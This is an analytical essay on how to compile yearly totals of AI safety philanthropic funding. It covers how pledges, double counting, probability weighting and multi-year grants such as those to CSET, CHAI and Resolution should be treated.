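In 2021 FLI received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. An award-year count would place all of it in 2021, at more than seven times the field's other funding that year. The overview excluded the gift from its chart, but another reader included part of it in a table for 2024 posted below the overview. The reader assumed that FLI could realise about $300 million and would give it away over ten years, and so entered $30 million for 2024, about a sixth of the $189 million total, but doubted that FLI would spend anywhere near that much. The following January, the overview's author calculated the 2024 figures from actual grant data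 and found that FLI's own grant programmes came to roughly $5 million and the year's total to $111.2 million.

The same table includes $20 million for a British government taskforce with a budget of £100 million, and notes that it was unclear how many years the budget covered. The overview shows what the major funders decided in each year, while the reader's table is closer to a guess at how much money the field would have available in 2024. That guess depends heavily on how long each donor takes to give.

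### Grants, plans and projections in the 2026 bulletin

Manifund's bulletin is the most current tally of the field. Its main table has one column for dollars "donated in 2025", which totals about $566 million, and another for dollars Manifund expects each funder to donate in 2026, which totals about $1,852 million. Neither column counts payments, even though both use the word "donated".

Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 column. Manifund added the public grants that the databases list under 2025 for two of Coefficient Giving's funds, $324.3 million from one and $85.0 million from the other. The second fund's 2025 figure fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in the two weeks to 1 October 2026, and Manifund suspects that Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants. The rest of the column combines SFF's recommendations, money Longview directed, actual donations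 through Manifund's own platform and an estimate for a fund that publishes no yearly figures.

The column for 2026 rests on several kinds of evidence:

| Basis of the 2026 figure | $ million | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A funder's plan or target | 1,400 | Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, plans to give "up to" $100 million |
| Manifund's estimates and private communications | 310 | The OpenAI Foundation, at $250 million for AI safety |
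| Results or expectations from grant rounds | 109 | SFF's $64 million |
| Ten months of giving, extended to a full year | 19 | BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that gave about $9 million by 1 November |
| A multi-year promise, divided by its years | 10 | The German GTR AI Safety Fund |
| Money left in a closing fund | 4 | The LTFF |

Plans and targets make up three quarters of the total. The largest is Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, already partly fulfilled by the large commitments it had made by September. Longview's $200 million has weaker support because it comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. In a later job advert, Longview said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

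The GTR entry is an example of spreading a commitment over several years. The investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, or €7 million to €17 million a year. Manifund entered roughly $10 million for 2026, a full year's share, even though Beckers launched the fund on 14 September.

One column lists past awards and the other lists future intentions. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compared the two and concluded that 2026 donations would be "a lot higher", with Coefficient Giving more than doubling its giving and Macroscopic more than tripling. Donations will almost certainly rise, but the multiples are less certain than they appear. Macroscopic's, for instance, compares $30 million for 2025 with the most it plans to give in 2026.

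Announced plans can turn out to be too low or too high. The earlier bulletin relied on SFF's announcement that it would give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, but SFF's main round alone then recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, that money seems never to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

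The columns can also count the same money in two different years. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years. If the 2025 column includes the whole award, any of it that BlueDot regrants in 2026 is counted again in the 2026 column. Money could also be counted twice within 2026, because the LTFF, which is closing, is sending most of its last $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a new platform for grant rounds, and both have a row for that year. Manifund accepts such overlaps because they barely change the overall picture, which is correct for totals of this size.

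Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants with about $3.5 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,900 grants. Trace draws on funders' databases, SFF's recommendations, American tax filings, recipients' disclosures and rough estimates for funders that don't report. These sources date funding differently. A tax filing can show payments, while a recipient may announce a single sum from several funders. For example, the commitments that FAR.AI announced in January 2026 came from supporters that include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, whose own records may already contain parts of the sum. A yearly total from Trace can therefore mix awards, payments and estimates, even if every record is accurate.

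Manifund wrote the bulletin mainly for people who want to apply for money, donate or work in grantmaking. For them, a funder's plan for the current year can be more useful than a precise record of the last one. The 2025 column mostly shows grants that funders decided on, and the 2026 column mostly shows grants they expect to decide on.

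## When should an announced pledge enter the total?

A pledge comes before any of the grants in Manifund's two columns. A compiler could count all of it in the year the donor announces it, or wait until the donor turns it into grants to named recipients or until the money is paid. She could also count it straight away but reduce the amount to reflect the chance that the donor never pays.

A yearly total of AI safety funding should include pledged money only once grants are approved. Large pledges usually cover several causes and often have no timetable, so the announced sum is a poor guide to how much will reach AI safety or when.

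### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion. At the same time, the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for work on the risks of more capable AI. Two months later, it still hadn't said how quickly it would give the money away, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. A compiler who counts pledges when donors announce them would add $25 billion to the 2025 total, about 44 times Manifund's total for the whole field that year.

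On 24 March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. This includes early spending towards the earlier $25 billion pledge, so the two pledges add up to less than $26 billion. The exact overlap is unclear because the $25 billion was only for health and resilience.

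The year covered by the plan also runs to March 2027, but The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes the same plan as at least $1 billion "this year". Spread evenly over that period, $1 billion would come to about $775 million in 2026 and $225 million in 2027.

The foundation has since announced money for individual programmes:

| 2026 | Programme | $ million | Stage at the announcement |
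|---|---|---|---|
| April | Life sciences | 100 | First grants |
| May | Economic futures | 250 | Initial commitment |
| About June | AI resilience | More than 130 | Foundation still finalising the grants |
| September | Public data for health | More than 125 | Initial grants |
| October | Second People-First AI Fund | 50 | Grants to 163 named nonprofits |

These pledges come to at least $655 million, and only the resilience money, about a fifth of the total, has much to do with AI safety. The health data grants described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) will pay for datasets on drug development and cancer vaccines, among other things. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (Siddarth and Zaremba) says that the $250 million for economic futures also covers partnerships and direct work, so not all of it will go out as grants.

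Even the resilience money is only partly for AI safety. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, but does not give the amount for each. If the four shared the $130 million equally, model safety would receive $32.5 million, about 3% of the $1 billion headline figure. The true share could be much higher or lower.

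The public announcements don't yet support Manifund's estimate that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is almost twice the whole resilience sum. The estimate may still be right, because Zaremba expected more grants to follow.

He also promised to publish details of the first grants soon. In late September the OpenAI Foundation homepage still linked to his essay as the latest news on resilience. A compiler using only the foundation's announcements would therefore have had almost no AI safety grants to enter then, although some recipients may have announced theirs.

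Payments are further behind, at nearly $200 million for September, according to Manifund. The approved agreements, at more than $750 million, were well ahead of the roughly $500 million that an even pace towards $1 billion would have reached after six months. So the foundation seems to be keeping its promise. Even counting only payments, its giving has grown sharply from 2024, when the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*).

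### The $1 billion pledged to OpenAI in 2015

When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit research lab in December 2015, it announced that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other backers had committed $1 billion to it. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

In March 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI wrote that it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Together that is roughly $135 million, or about a seventh of the pledge. Musk's 2024 complaint put his gifts at more than $44 million, but later filings in the case gave a figure of about $38 million.

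Counting the pledge in the 2015 total would have added about 300 times Farquhar's estimate for the whole field that year. Much of OpenAI's research wasn't about safety, so counting even the $135 million would overstate safety funding.

The case also shows that a pledge can name its recipient without being a commitment. The announcement said the money was for OpenAI, but it gave only the group's combined sum, not how much each donor had approved or when they would pay. A compiler should look for a stated amount from a particular funder before counting a pledge.

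The donors did not necessarily break their pledges, since OpenAI set up a for-profit business in 2019 and raised capital from investors instead. Beaty found in tax filings that the nonprofit's yearly expenses then fell from $51 million to $3.3 million.

### The FTX Future Fund

Counting only named grants doesn't always keep a total accurate. The FTX Future Fund gave money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, to AI safety and several other causes. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September its commitments had reached about $160 million.

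FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it probably could not honour many of its committed grants. Some recipients therefore had an approved grant but no money, and others had money that FTX's creditors might reclaim.

The online overview of AI safety funding from the previous section estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. It leaves out all grants made after 1 August because recipients had to return many of them. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover certain payments made in the 90 days before the filing. In this case, that period began in mid-August, about two weeks after the overview's cut-off.

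The cut-off is sensible but rough. The estimate comes from the fund's grants database, so it could include grants that the fund approved before August but never paid. It leaves out any later grants that recipients kept. The estate could also challenge some payments made well before the 90-day period. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, later agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

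A total based on payments would have left out the unpaid grants from the start, but it would still have needed correcting for the refunds, more than a year later in the case of Effective Ventures. None of the four counting methods would have given the correct total for 2022 at the time.

### The Anthropic founders

The 80% pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders are harder to date than any of these because the founders haven't said when they will give. As far as anyone has reported, the pledges aren't legally binding.

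Forbes put each founder's stake at just over 1.8% early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The pledges were then worth about:

*7 × 1.8% × $380 billion × 80% = $38 billion*

At a valuation of $850 billion, which some traders were already betting on that spring, the same calculation gives about $86 billion. A tally of pledges would then grow by $48 billion even though the founders had promised nothing new.

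The founders can give on this scale only once they can sell shares or transfer them to charities. A stock market listing makes that much easier, although early shareholders usually have to wait some months before selling. The money could therefore arrive years after the pledge, spread over many years. Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety.

Even the date of payment can be ambiguous. Many wealthy Americans give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants later. Once the donor transfers shares to the account, she has legally given them away, but no safety organisation can use the money yet, and it may stay there indefinitely. A tally of AI safety funding should count the money when the account makes a grant to a safety organisation. Counting the transfer into the account as well would count the same money twice.

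Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company has promised to match their gifts. The match is separate money, but it depends on what the employees actually give. Anthropic has also made promises unrelated to the founders' 80%. The Next Web lists $200 million for work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, neither of which is obviously AI safety funding.

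### Projections are not pledges

Forecasts of giving from AI wealth are larger still. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees had about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be about $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has since used a figure of roughly $40 billion. According to The Next Web, he says this projection depends on both companies listing their shares.

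The figure of $40 billion a year is a projection that assumes a 10% annual giving rate, and nobody has promised that amount. For the OpenAI Foundation, 10% would be $13 billion a year at the October 2025 value of its shares, but the foundation has promised at least $1 billion for its first year of large-scale giving. The projection also depends heavily on share prices. Ransohoff estimates that it could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave at a faster rate. It could also shrink if AI companies lost value.

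Ransohoff's $370 billion projection already includes the founders' wealth and the foundation's shares, so adding the founders' $38 billion pledge or the foundation's $25 billion pledge counts that money twice.

### Weighting pledges by probability

Scaling pledges down for risk looks like a reasonable compromise between counting all of a pledge and counting none. The calculation is simple:

*expected funding in a year = pledge × share for AI safety × chance of payment × part falling in that year*

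Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion has a 95% chance of being paid and 77.5% of the money falls in 2026. If a tenth of it goes to AI safety, the expected figure for 2026 is $74 million. If a quarter does, it is $184 million. The share would have to be about 34% to reach Manifund's $250 million. The chance of payment hardly matters here, since nearly all the uncertainty is about how much of the money is for AI safety.

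For other pledges, the chance of payment matters a great deal, and past cases are a poor guide to it:

| Pledge or plan | Announced, $ million | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's backers, 2015 | 1,000 | About 135 received |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | 100 to 1,000 | About 160 committed by September, partly unpaid or reclaimed |
| Navigation Fund | 20 a year | Apparently nothing |
| SFF, 2026 | 20 to 40 | 63 recommended in the main round |
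| OpenAI Foundation, March 2026 | At least 1,000 | More than 750 approved and nearly 200 paid by September |

The amounts paid in these cases range from nothing to more than the donor first announced. SFF has made grants every year since 2019, while the FTX Future Fund was new and relied on one company's fortune. A compiler could reasonably give SFF's plans a high weight, but would have little basis for choosing between a weight of 30% and one of 80% for the Anthropic pledges.

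A probability-weighted total can also hide a risk that all the donors share, which matters to anyone planning a budget. If the founders' $38 billion had an even chance of being paid, the weighted total would be $19 billion. But all seven fortunes depend on the same share price, so the amount paid could be close to zero or close to $38 billion.

Weighted figures can still help a funder with its own planning, because it can state its assumptions and change them. They cause problems in a published series because the total would change whenever the compiler changed her mind about a donor, even if nobody had given more or less.

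### How one sum gets counted twice

The People-First AI Fund, the OpenAI Foundation's programme for community nonprofits, shows how double counting happens. It isn't AI safety funding, but its records are unusually complete. OpenAI promised the first $50 million in July 2025, and the foundation awarded $40.5 million of it in December. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* explains that the remaining $9.5 million followed in 2026, when the foundation also committed another $50 million. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) named the recipients of the second $50 million on 1 October.

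A compiler can keep track of this with the same kind of identity that applies to outstanding commitments:

*open pledges at year end = open pledges at the start + new pledges − grants made under them − pledges withdrawn*

No pledge was withdrawn here, so the record in millions of dollars is short:

| Year | Open at start | New pledges | Grants | Open at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 50 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
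| 2026 | 9.5 | 50 | 59.5 | 0 |

The fund gave away $100 million in total, but adding the pledges to the grants gives $200 million. The second $50 million is also part of the $1 billion promised in March, so a list of every announcement would count it three times.

A safety grant could be counted as many as four times. If the foundation gives a lab $10 million from its resilience programme, that money is already included in the $25 billion, $1 billion and $130 million pledges, and the lab will probably announce it too. The compiler should enter the $10 million once, in the year of the award, and subtract it from the open balance of each pledge that includes it.

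Joint announcements can also be counted twice. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to help cities use AI in public services. Someone who credits the full sum to each foundation would record $100 million.

After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost their grants. When it funded one of their projects, the records could include two commitments for the same project, only one of which ever paid for work. A compiler has to remove the FTX grant from the total to avoid counting both.

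Two different promises can also be mistaken for one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (September 2026) reported a $1 billion commitment by OpenAI to help protect essential services from cyberattacks. This commitment is separate from the foundation's $1 billion. It doesn't belong in a total of philanthropic grants because it consists of AI tools, training and technical help.

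### The case for a separate column

Pledges affect what people do long before any money arrives, which is the best argument for reporting them. Funders need time to recruit and train people who can judge grants. A Coefficient Giving employee has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in November 2025 and made more than $140 million of grants that year. If Anthropic's founders are going to give much larger sums, funders and charities should start hiring before the first awards appear in a database, but a tally limited to approved grants would give them no advance notice of the money.

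The FTX case showed that relying on such warnings can harm people. Some people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX money became available, and within months it was gone. Funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were competing for it.

Compilers should still list pledges, but in a separate column that is never added to the grants. A combined total would hide details that someone deciding whether to hire needs: when the donor expects to pay, what has to happen first, whether the pledge is binding, which causes it covers, and how much of it the donor has already turned into grants.

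The entry for the OpenAI Foundation would record at least $1 billion for all causes by March 2027, with an unknown portion for AI safety. The entry for Anthropic's seven founders would record 80% of their shareholdings, with no date and no stated portion for AI safety. If the compiler also gives a dollar value for the shareholdings, she should include the valuation she used and its date.

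## How can a multi-year grant be spread across years?

The simplest way to spread a multi-year grant is to divide it equally among the months of its term. This is usually the best method for comparing one year with another, but it requires a stated term, and recipients often spend the money faster or slower than an equal split implies.

A compiler can choose among five methods:

| Method | Data needed | Main weakness |
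|---|---|---|
| Award-year basis | Amount and award date | One long grant can dominate a year |
| Even spreading by month | Amount, start date and term | Assumes steady spending over the whole term |
| Slow start | The same, plus a spending pattern | The pattern is usually a guess |
| Payment dates | The date and size of each instalment | Funders rarely publish them |
| Moving average | Yearly award totals only | Treats every grant as equally long |

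### The formulas

Even spreading by month uses one formula for each grant:

*amount in a year = grant × months of the term falling in that year ÷ total months in the term*

Splitting a multi-year grant by month works better than splitting it equally by year because many grants start late in the year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records an October 2017 award of $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Three of the 36 months fall in 2017, so a monthly split assigns $312,500 to that year. An equal yearly split would assign it $1.25 million, four times as much.

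A slow-start schedule gives the early months less weight, because new teams take time to hire. One version assumes that spending rises steadily during the first year and then stays level. The first month has a weight of 1/12, the second 2/12, and so on up to the twelfth. Every later month has a weight of 1. The formula becomes:

*amount in a year = grant × weights of the months falling in that year ÷ sum of all the weights*

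The weights for a three-year grant add up to 30.5, and the first twelve months account for 6.5 of that. This puts about 21% of the money in the first twelve months, compared with 33% if it were spread evenly. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) assumed a slower start for one batch of mostly academic grants, with no spending in the award year.

Counting by payment date requires no assumption about how long a grant lasts, and a moving average requires only the total awarded each year. Todd averaged over three years for his 2019 figure, but a compiler can choose a longer or shorter period.

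### Three large grants

Three grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) show how much these methods can differ. The first was $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017, which Open Philanthropy (2017) described as $10 million a year for three years. The second was $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates that award to January 2019. The third, from January 2021, gave CHAI about $12 million over five years.

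Most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was general AI research, so some people compiling a safety total would leave out the grant it received. The grant is still a good test case for spreading funding across years because its payment schedule is public.

Assume that each term starts on the first day of the award month. The OpenAI grant then comes to $833,333 a month, with 10 months in 2017, 12 in each of the next two years and 2 in 2020. CSET's grant comes to $11 million a year and CHAI's to about $2.4 million. In millions of dollars:

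| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| CSET | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| CHAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| **Total, spread by month** | 8.3 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| **Total, award-year basis** | 30.0 | 0 | 55.0 | 0 | 12.0 |

The award-year total is zero in 2018 and 2020, although these grants were still paying for work, while the spread total is at least $8.3 million in both years. Spreading the grants also assigns $31.6 million of the $97 million to 2022 through 2025, when the award-year total is zero.

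Spreading grants across years doesn't remove every jump in the totals. The total still doubles in 2019, because CSET's grant began while OpenAI's was running, and it drops by 40% in 2020, when OpenAI's grant ended. Some of this change is real, since Open Philanthropy was supporting two large organisations at once in 2019 and only one for most of 2020.

A three-year moving average of the same awards gives $10 million for each of 2017 and 2018, $28.3 million for 2019, $18.3 million for 2020 and $22.3 million for 2021. It drops to $4 million in 2022 because it counts CSET's five-year grant for only three years. A centred average, which uses the year before, the year itself and the year after, lags less but can count money too early. It would assign a third of CSET's grant to 2018, before Open Philanthropy had awarded it.

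### Start dates and payment dates

The award date only approximates the start of a grant's term. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019), which announced CSET's funding, is dated 28 February 2019, although the award date is January. If the five years began in March, the amount counted in 2019 falls from $11 million to $9.2 million, and the other $1.8 million moves to 2024. An error of a month or two is tolerable for a grant this long, but it matters more for a one-year grant awarded in November or December, most of which belongs to the next year.

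Where payment dates are available, they can be used to check the even monthly method. TechStory's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Funding Controversy*, which retells an investigation by TechCrunch (2023), says OpenAI received the $30 million as three gifts of $10 million between 2017 and 2019. Monthly spreading assigns $8.3 million to 2017, $10 million each to 2018 and 2019, and $1.7 million to 2020. If OpenAI received one gift in each year, these figures differ from the payments by only $1.7 million in 2017 and again in 2020.

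Foundation tax returns can show payments for other grants, but their years may not match calendar years. The Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2022 covers July 2022 to June 2023, so a payment made in January 2023 appears on the 2022 form. A compiler who has only the total for each tax year could assign half to each calendar year, but that works badly for grants paid every January. A $10 million payment in January 2023 would be counted as $5 million in 2022 and $5 million in 2023.

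### Which grants start slowly?

CSET was a new organisation in 2019, so it probably could not spend $11 million in its first year as easily as in its fourth. With the slow-start weights, its grant comes to $6.6 million in 2019 and $12.1 million in each of the next four years. OpenAI had been operating since 2015 and CHAI since 2016, so there is less reason to delay their spending. Applying the slow start to CSET alone changes the combined series as follows, in millions of dollars:

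| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even by month | 8.3 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Slow start for CSET | 8.3 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The 2019 peak falls by $4.4 million, and the 2020 decline shrinks from 40% to 17%. Assuming a slow start for every grant would be a mistake, because it would cut OpenAI's 2017 figure to $4.5 million and raise its 2018 figure to $11.7 million. Support for an organisation that was already operating would then appear to grow by 160% in a year.

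Hiring plans can help a compiler decide how much of a grant to assign to each year. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the funder's description of a three-year grant of $28,675,000, dated September 2025, to expand FAR.AI's research team and add new programmes. In January 2026, FAR.AI said in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it was growing from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year.

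Suppose the team grows steadily from 15 to 30 during the first year and then stays at 30. If the money supports everyone equally, spending follows the average headcount, which is 22.5 in the first year and 30 in the second and third. The first year then gets 27% of the grant, or $7.8 million. If the money pays only for the additional researchers, the averages are 7.5, 15 and 15, and the first year gets 20%, or $5.7 million. Equal shares would give the first year $9.6 million. Counting only the additional researchers fits the grant's stated purpose better, although some of the money will go to fellowships and other costs that don't follow headcount.

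### CSET's term was only a plan

CSET's first grant was due to last until the end of 2023, but Open Philanthropy added about $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38,920,000 over three years, awarded when the original grant still had 29 months to run.

Open Philanthropy said the August award was meant to "augment" the original support, particularly for work on security and AI. CSET may therefore have been expanding with money still in hand, rather than having spent its first grant early. Either way, the original five-year schedule no longer described how much CSET could spend each year.

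The new grant's three-year term is also an unreliable guide to which years the money covers. The term ends in July 2024 if counted from August 2021, but CSET reported total funds of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, also says that the money would last through 2025. Both sources give the increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's figure. A compiler should enter only one amount, preferably the funder's, because the rest of the database comes from the same source.

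There are at least three ways to combine the 2019 and August 2021 grants:

1. Let the stated terms overlap, so that both grants count from August 2021.
2. Start the second grant when the first one ends.
3. Pool the second grant with whatever should remain of the first, and spread the sum to the new end date.

For the third method, 31 of the first grant's 60 months had passed by the end of July 2021, so even spreading implies that CSET had $26.6 million left. Adding $38.9 million gives $65.5 million for the 53 months to December 2025, or about $1.24 million a month. Leaving out the smaller January award, the results in millions of dollars are:

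| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| One after the other | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Pool | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12.6 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 0 |

Pooling fits the public record best. If the terms overlap, CSET has nothing from these grants in 2025. If they run one after the other, it has $13 million in 2026, after the period that CSET said its funds covered. Staff numbers also make the overlap less plausible, because CSET had more than 50 full-time staff in 2021, and $24 million in the next year would have been up to $480,000 per person, compared with about $300,000 under pooling. This is a rough check, since CSET planned to hire more people and had other funders.

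### Renewals that come early or late

CHAI's January 2021 renewal also came early, seven months before the end of the five-year, $5,555,550 grant that Open Philanthropy had made in August 2016. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a two-year, $200,000 top-up that was still running too. If all three terms overlap, CHAI gets $1.2 million in 2020, $3.1 million in 2021 and $2.4 million in 2022. If the renewal starts only when the 2016 grant ends, the 2021 figure is $1.7 million, and funding rises in 2022 instead of falling.

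For CHAI, the later start is more reasonable, because Open Philanthropy called the 2021 grant a renewal and gave no new end date. Using the later start would lower the 2021 total in the three-grant example from $13.4 million to $12 million. The 2019 supplement should instead overlap with the original grant, because it paid for extra student and postdoctoral research.

Based on these cases, a compiler could pool grants when the funder or recipient gives a new end date for the combined money. Without such a date, the compiler could count a renewal as starting when the previous grant ends, and let a supplement or a grant for a new project overlap with the earlier grant. Someone has to read the grant descriptions to apply this rule, so a compiler with thousands of grants could apply it only to the largest ones.

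Renewals can also come late. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists $2 million for CSET's cybersecurity programme over 24 months, awarded in November 2019. A second award, of $3 million over 36 months, followed in March 2022. Counting each grant in full in its award year makes the foundation's support appear to grow by half, although both grants come to $1 million a year. Spreading each grant over its term from its award month leaves a four-month gap, from November 2021 through February 2022.

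CSET probably kept the programme running during those four months, perhaps with money left from the first grant or from other funders. The Hewlett Foundation later dated the programme's launch to 2020, so the first grant's spending may have started and ended later than the award date suggests. A compiler can close a short gap by extending the first term to the start of the second, but should record the change.

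### Missing and mixed terms

When neither the funder nor the recipient states a grant's term, the compiler has to assume one. Twelve AI grants from Coefficient Giving have stated terms of two to five years. The median is three years, and six of the twelve have that term. The grants went to OpenAI, CSET, CHAI, MIRI, FAR.AI, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and BERI, a Berkeley charity.

When a grant's term is unknown, three years is a sensible assumption for a large grant to an established organisation. It would be too long for most small grants to individuals, and perhaps for many medium-sized ones, because funders are more likely to mention a term when it is long. A compiler can show how much the assumption matters by calculating the series twice, once with one-year terms for the unknown grants and once with three-year terms. If funding grows in one series but not in the other, the data are not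 enough to show whether it grew.

A grant's stated term may not show how much of the money belongs to each year. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years, with one year of support for machine learning researchers and two years of support for work with CHAI. It did not say how much was for each. The first year's share could be anywhere from about half, if nearly all the money was for CHAI, to almost all, if nearly all was for the researchers. Dividing the grant evenly over the stated two years puts half in the first year, which is the low end of that range.

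Some gifts have no fixed use when the funder makes them. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to RAND, an American research organisation, for its president to spend at his discretion, and he later divided it among several initiatives. The gift belongs in the year Open Philanthropy made it if the compiler is counting awards, but a compiler who spreads grants across years should wait for details of the initiatives to find out when the work took place and how much of it concerned AI safety.

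Compilers also have to decide how to spread amended amounts, like CHAI's. If the April 2024 update added money, a compiler who saved the earlier figure could spread the original amount over all 60 months and the increase over the remaining 21.

### Money given to regrantors

A grant to a regrantor, an organisation that makes grants with other people's money, can be dated by the original award or by the regrantor's awards. Suppose a foundation gives a fund $6 million in December 2025 for two years of grantmaking, and the fund awards $2 million in 2026, $3 million in 2027 and $1 million in 2028. Counting the foundation's award puts all $6 million in 2025. Spreading that award over its two-year term puts about $3 million in each of 2026 and 2027. Counting the fund's awards puts each amount in the year the fund awarded it.

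To total the money reaching researchers, the compiler should count the fund's awards and spread each over its own term. She should leave out the foundation's grant to the fund, except for any part that pays the fund's own staff. A running balance of the money the fund has received, minus its grants and running costs, shows how much it has yet to award.

In the example, assuming no running costs, the fund holds $6 million at the end of 2025, $4 million at the end of 2026 and $1 million at the end of 2027. Each balance is money that has not yet reached a researcher. Listing it separately in a tally avoids counting it twice or leaving it out.

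Grants in regrantors' own records can be hard to assign to a year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795 made since November 2020, with a single payout date of 2 April 2021, so some may have been decided in 2020. The fund also expected up to $220,000 of the money back, about 13% of the total, and had reserved $26,500 for possible later spending. It had passed two more grants, worth $120,000, to private funders. Those two don't belong in the fund's total but may appear in the private funders' records.

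The LTFF was also applying to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million. If SFF approved the grant, a compiler would have to leave it out of SFF's total.

### The conditional part of Resolution's grant

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution raises several of these problems. The grant consists of a base of $108 million and a conditional $52 million. Resolution has not said how long the money is meant to last, how the $52 million is divided between hiring and computing, whether it could receive only part of that $52 million, or how much of the base it will regrant.

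A compiler could enter $108 million, $160 million or a weighted sum:

*weighted amount = 108 + chance that the conditions are met × 52*

An even chance gives $134 million, and an 80% chance gives about $150 million. An entry of $160 million matches the figure Coefficient Giving uses, so it is easier to reconcile with the funder's yearly totals, which presumably include the grant in full. But it counts $52 million that Coefficient Giving may never owe.

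As with pledges, weighting by probability is better suited to forecasts. No public record supports one probability over another, and if the extra money is paid either in full or not at all, the weighted figure of $134 million is certain to be wrong.

For a published series, $108 million is the better entry, with the other $52 million in a separate column. The compiler can move money from that column into the series in the year that Resolution meets the conditions, so the 2026 figure stays the same whether or not the hiring succeeds.

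In a spread series, the unknown term matters even more than the conditional part. Suppose that the term starts on 1 October 2026, so that three months fall in 2026. The 2026 figures, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Amount counted | 2-year term | 3-year term | 5-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 134 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 160 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 8.0 |

Using $160 million instead of $108 million raises the 2026 figure by 48%, and using a two-year term instead of a five-year one multiplies it by 2.5. Equal monthly shares may also overstate early spending, because Resolution is a new organisation that is still hiring. The usual slow-start weights may not fit either, because Resolution can buy computing power more quickly than it can recruit researchers.

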